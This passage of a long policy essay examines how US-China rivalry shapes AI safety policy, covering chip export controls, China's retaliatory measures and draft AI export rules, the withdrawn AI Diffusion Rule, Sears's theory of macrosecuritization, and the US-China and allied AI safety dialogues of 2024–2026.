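Critics answer that talk of national security helped make some of these topics hopeless. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and finds it in both governments and companies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI for military and surveillance purposes. A month later, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". If officials hear often enough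 that rules help China, they will consider a proposal to test AI for reliability unpatriotic before they read it.

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that security is the goal and asks whether deregulation achieves it. The case for deregulation rests on three assumptions.

- **A lead lasts.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
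- **Rules slow innovation a lot.** Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.
- **Speed brings more security than the missing safeguards would have.** Abiri replies that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and in the long term encourages countries to deploy systems they can't control.

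The first reply's conclusion is sound, but the number it relies on is weak evidence. Scores on an easy test converge as every model approaches 100%, regardless of which model is ahead. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind still supports the view that an American lead lasts months, not years.

The second reply is the weakest because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns pollution, as Abiri acknowledges. A rule that delays a new AI model by three months might do more damage to an eight-month lead than an emissions standard does to a carmaker. The third reply is the strongest, since it is hard to see how dropping the checks that keep AI from helping people make biological weapons would make a country safer from them.

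Abiri mainly criticizes people who use the race with China to argue against rules. Safety advocates who worked through national-security institutions used the race to argue for rules, including chip controls and government testing, so they can fairly say that the article isn't about them. But those who encouraged officials to value every month of the lead over China made chip controls easier to achieve and reliability tests harder.

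The race argument doesn't always succeed, though. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously. The argument also applies to every kind of AI rule, so it can't by itself explain why tests for biological weapons were kept and work on discrimination was dropped. Party politics and the need for an adversary explain that better. The critics' best example is accidents, which Lutnick left off his list in June 2025 even though preventing them had no obvious political opponents.

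## The cost to international trust

A dangerous AI model can do harm far from the country that built it, so governments will sometimes need to warn each other, compare test results or agree on limits, all of which take some trust. Export controls and orders to cut off foreign users treat foreigners as a threat, and critics say that advocates who backed such measures made international agreements harder to reach. If the critics are right, the loss should be counted in C, because talks with Chinese scientists and allied governments are another way to reduce risk.

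### China's answers to the chip controls

The day after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its October 2022 rules, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to protect its dominance in technology. That December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. It then introduced its own export controls, which from August 2023 required Chinese exporters to have a licence to sell gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened the chip rules again, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban about a year later, during a trade truce.

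The three chip bills of 2026 drew a similar protest. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu's complaint was about supply chains and the treatment of Chinese companies.

Suspicion of the chips themselves may matter more for safety. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had back doors, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* had proposed such features to keep chips from reaching unauthorized users. A future treaty on AI might need chips that both sides can check, but Chinese buyers won't want a checking device installed if they think it is for spying.

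On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 14 of the 40 would go on a prohibited list and 26 on a restricted list. China would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for defense or critical infrastructure. It could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or with certain world-leading capabilities.

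AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers installing such a model abroad but not using it over the internet. A company in Jakarta could still send questions to a restricted model in China, but the developer might need a licence to install the model on a server in Jakarta.

China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and ensure "that AI remains under human control", according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). BIS never mentioned loss of control when it announced the 2022 chip rules, so China's official reasons were closer to the safety advocates' concerns than America's had been. The ministry may have been using safety language to make the restrictions look respectable, though, since the same draft covers solar panel technology, which raises no concern about loss of control.

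It is unclear to what extent the draft was retaliation. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as routine and not aimed at any country. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that it could be a response to Western countries' own demands for sovereignty over key technologies. Seventeen of the 40 items have nothing to do with AI, which suggests a broader trade policy. American controls probably made the draft easier to justify, but China had reasons to control its open models anyway, since some of them are among the world's best.

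### What Chinese researchers object to

Zilan Qian objects mostly to how American safety researchers behave. As Silicon Ranch recounts it, some of them share their work on export controls with Chinese nationals, or assume that Chinese colleagues support the controls. Qian finds it strange to expect someone from China to help with such research. She cites a Chinese saying, "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's views depend on their position. If Americans call chip controls "AI safety", an invitation to work on AI safety can sound to a Chinese scientist like a request to help hold back Chinese laboratories.

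Silicon Ranch replies that RAND can work on controls while other organizations, such as METR and Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, build relationships. Some cooperation on safety frameworks has succeeded while the controls were in force. The essay also calls it condescending to assume that Chinese companies need Western help to care about safety. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but Anthropic can't easily do it because it both publishes safety research and campaigns for tighter controls.

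Other people who work on US-China relations object to what Americans say about China. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, responds to a congressional report titled "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must" in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026). Xiao writes that such beliefs, whether or not the evidence fully supports them, lead Washington to see AI competition more as a matter of security than of innovation. In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, the host says that Americans justify export controls by claiming that China "doesn't care about AI safety", and doubts the claim.

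These few examples can't show how many Chinese researchers feel this way. Some may not feel free to criticize either government, and others may have stopped answering emails from Americans without saying so publicly.

### Sorting allies into tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, was the most ambitious use of export controls on AI. It divided the world into three groups, and it upset countries that had no quarrel with the United States.

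| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| More than 100 other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland | A national cap |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia | Almost none |

The basic cap was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, per country through 2027. Small orders didn't count towards it, and a government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. The rule was also the first to control the weights of the most powerful closed models.

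Advocates who wanted fewer places where someone could train a dangerous model had good reason to like the rule. Anthropic supported it, though it also wanted countries in the middle group to be able to earn more chips through good security. But the rule put ten members of the European Union in the first group and seventeen in the middle one, although the EU is a single market. The European Commission objected at once. The rule also put Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, in the same group as countries with no American alliance.

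On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. One reason it gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Some China hawks also wanted allies to have easier access to chips. On 15 May, FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, urged BIS to tighten controls where chips were likely to be diverted and relax them for allies and partners.

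Withdrawing the rule removed the insult but left buyers unsure what would replace it. Chris McGuire pointed out on ChinaTalk that the Trump administration chose not to enforce the Biden-era controls on exporting models and then imposed its own on Anthropic. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres brought back some of the sorting by country. Singapore, which helps the United States develop methods for testing AI, is one of the five countries where most buyers now need a licence for advanced chips.

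### Toolmakers and cut-off customers

The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to match American limits on chipmaking machines. The Dutch machine maker ASML got more than a third of its sales from China in 2024. The deadline would be hard to ignore because BIS can claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that depend on American parts or know-how. A Dutch minister might share American worries about Chinese chips and still resent a deadline set by a foreign legislature.

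According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, governments used to coordinate most export controls through groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of sensitive goods. The United States now often acts alone and even negotiates over its controls in trade deals, which CSIS thinks puts the controls' long-term credibility at risk. An ally that gives up sales to China for security will feel foolish if Washington later trades its own controls away. This matters to safety advocates because the controls on chipmaking machines, which Toner thinks are the best justified, depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

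Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic initially made no exception for allies. On its face, it treated a British government tester the same way as a Chinese intelligence officer. *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, published by the transatlantic think tank CEPA, argues that the sudden ban and its equally sudden end created justified doubts about the United States as a partner and its companies as suppliers. CEPA also thinks officials exaggerated the danger from the models, but a foreign customer can consider the danger real and still want a supplier that won't cut off access without warning.

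That customer could choose a Chinese model. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Chinese companies had taken the lead in open models, and that even major American firms use these models because they can run them on their own servers. No government can switch off a model that a customer has downloaded. If the June episode pushes customers towards open models whose safeguards anyone can remove, it will make misuse somewhat easier.

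There isn't much evidence yet that this has happened. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, five weeks after the letter. Diplomats usually need longer than that to prepare such agreements, so the letter probably didn't cause them.

### Sears's theory of why states fail

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why states so often fail to act against dangers to the whole human species. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces his dissertation abstract. Sears distinguished between leaders presenting a danger as a threat to their nation, which calls for strength against rivals, and presenting it as a threat to humanity, which calls for restraint by everyone. He called the second "macrosecuritization". No world government can speak for humanity,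 so the outcome depends on the great powers. In his account, macrosecuritization fails when these powers fear "the Other" more than the common danger.

Which fear prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threats. Safety advocates are one of those domestic groups.

Sears examined three cases: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. The atomic case fits his theory best. In 1946 the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but it wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither trusted the other enough to go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

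In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must win. A critic soon applied Sears's theory to the essays, counting 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity", and argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to describe.

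The critic's best argument is that a government may not use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner, like Amodei, hoped that a country well ahead of its rivals could spend about six months of its lead on safety. But officials who had won that lead by treating AI as a matter of national survival would have to stop thinking that way just as their policy succeeded, and past cases suggest this is hard. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb effort had failed. In the late 1950s, American politicians campaigned about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. If the critic is right, the lead from chip controls may be hardest to use for safety when it is largest.

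The critic also thought safety experts could influence which story governments believed, and named Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano as examples. On this view, advocates who adopted the language of national rivalry wasted an opportunity few others had.

### Objections to the theory

Three detailed cases are few for a theory with three explanatory variables, and one of the cases isn't over. The Biological Weapons Convention is also hard to classify. Rivals agreed during the Cold War to ban a whole class of weapons, but the treaty had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program. President Nixon had given up America's biological weapons in 1969 partly because they added little to its nuclear arsenal and might help poorer enemies. So national self-interest produced some of the restraint that Sears associated with concern for humanity.

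It is also hard to tell what caused what. Two governments that already distrust each other will tend to describe a new technology as a national threat and not to cooperate on it, so the description may be a symptom of the distrust rather than a cause. Stalin had spies inside the Manhattan Project and had started his own bomb program before the American proposal, so he might well have refused a more generous offer.

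Another problem is that Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure includes failing to deal with the danger, so such failures are dangerous by definition. Whether national framing causes them still needs evidence. Aschenbrenner's critic accepted this point when readers raised it, and called the definition slippery.

States may also treat AI as a security issue whatever advocates say, as Leicht now argues. One reader told the critic in 2024 that security officials might be the only people who could persuade Republicans to take AI safety seriously. The critic replied, correctly, that Republicans care about other things too, but didn't say which of those would have worked.

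Sears's two stories can also support each other. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, a study of nuclear policy, Lewis-Jones (2025) calls the two kinds of security "often intertwined". Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials made a national-security argument for cooperation in 2026, defending AI safety talks as a way for Washington to learn about Beijing's progress and weaknesses. Speaking for humanity isn't automatically safe either. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether Sears's approach would safeguard humanity or "globalise power".

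### Talks that continued

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, nineteen months after the first chip controls, and the meeting went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans saw them as specialized work on AI risks.

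China used the meeting to protest against American restrictions on its AI industry, including the chip controls. Tarun Chhabra, a key architect of those restrictions, co-led the American team. No second round took place before Biden left office. Still, in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi agreed to new AI talks in May 2026. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that they also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But according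 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, which is close to what Sears would have predicted.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on foreign data centres took effect. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai had predicted that running the AI talks through trade negotiators would steer the talks towards export controls. This could help advocates who want to exchange chips for safety commitments, but it could also let a tariff dispute delay an agreement on testing.

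Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up on decisions, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". The American testing centre is not yet that kind of agency. Its budget is $10 million, and its senior staff are due to move to the White House.

Scientists also kept meeting. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Chinese ones such as Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024 they jointly proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. A separate forum, which brings Chinese officials together with scholars, business people and policy experts from China and the US, met for the third time in August 2026, according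 to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). These meetings all began after the chip controls, which therefore didn't make cooperation impossible. But the people who attend are the ones most willing to cooperate, so the meetings are weak evidence about everyone else.

American allies have kept working together on testing since the June cut-off. In 2024 they set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members met in Seoul in July, within weeks of the cut-off, and completed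 their first guidance on good testing practice.

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the idea of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They hadn't come to see AI safety as merely a cover for American interests, whatever they thought of American export controls.

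### Old distrust and new

Much of China's distrust predates the chip controls and, by Toner's account, the cases against ZTE and Huawei. The distrust is also mutual. China's internet filters block American AI services, as Lohn notes, and the American companies refuse to serve China. The two countries would disagree about Taiwan even without the chip controls.

The controls added specific grievances: China's protest in Geneva, its suspicion of tracking devices, and the awkward conversations that Qian describes. But they don't explain why the Geneva delegations were so badly matched, or why the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors half a century earlier. Most plausibly, the controls made a poor relationship somewhat worse. Advocates are responsible for only part of that, since Washington would probably have imposed some controls anyway.

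Allies were much less distrustful to begin with, so more of the damage is new. Poland had no reason to worry about access to American chips until the diffusion rule capped its supply, and European companies had little reason to fear losing an American model overnight until June 2026. No one has shown that advocates had any part in the June letter, but Anthropic publicly supported the diffusion rule.
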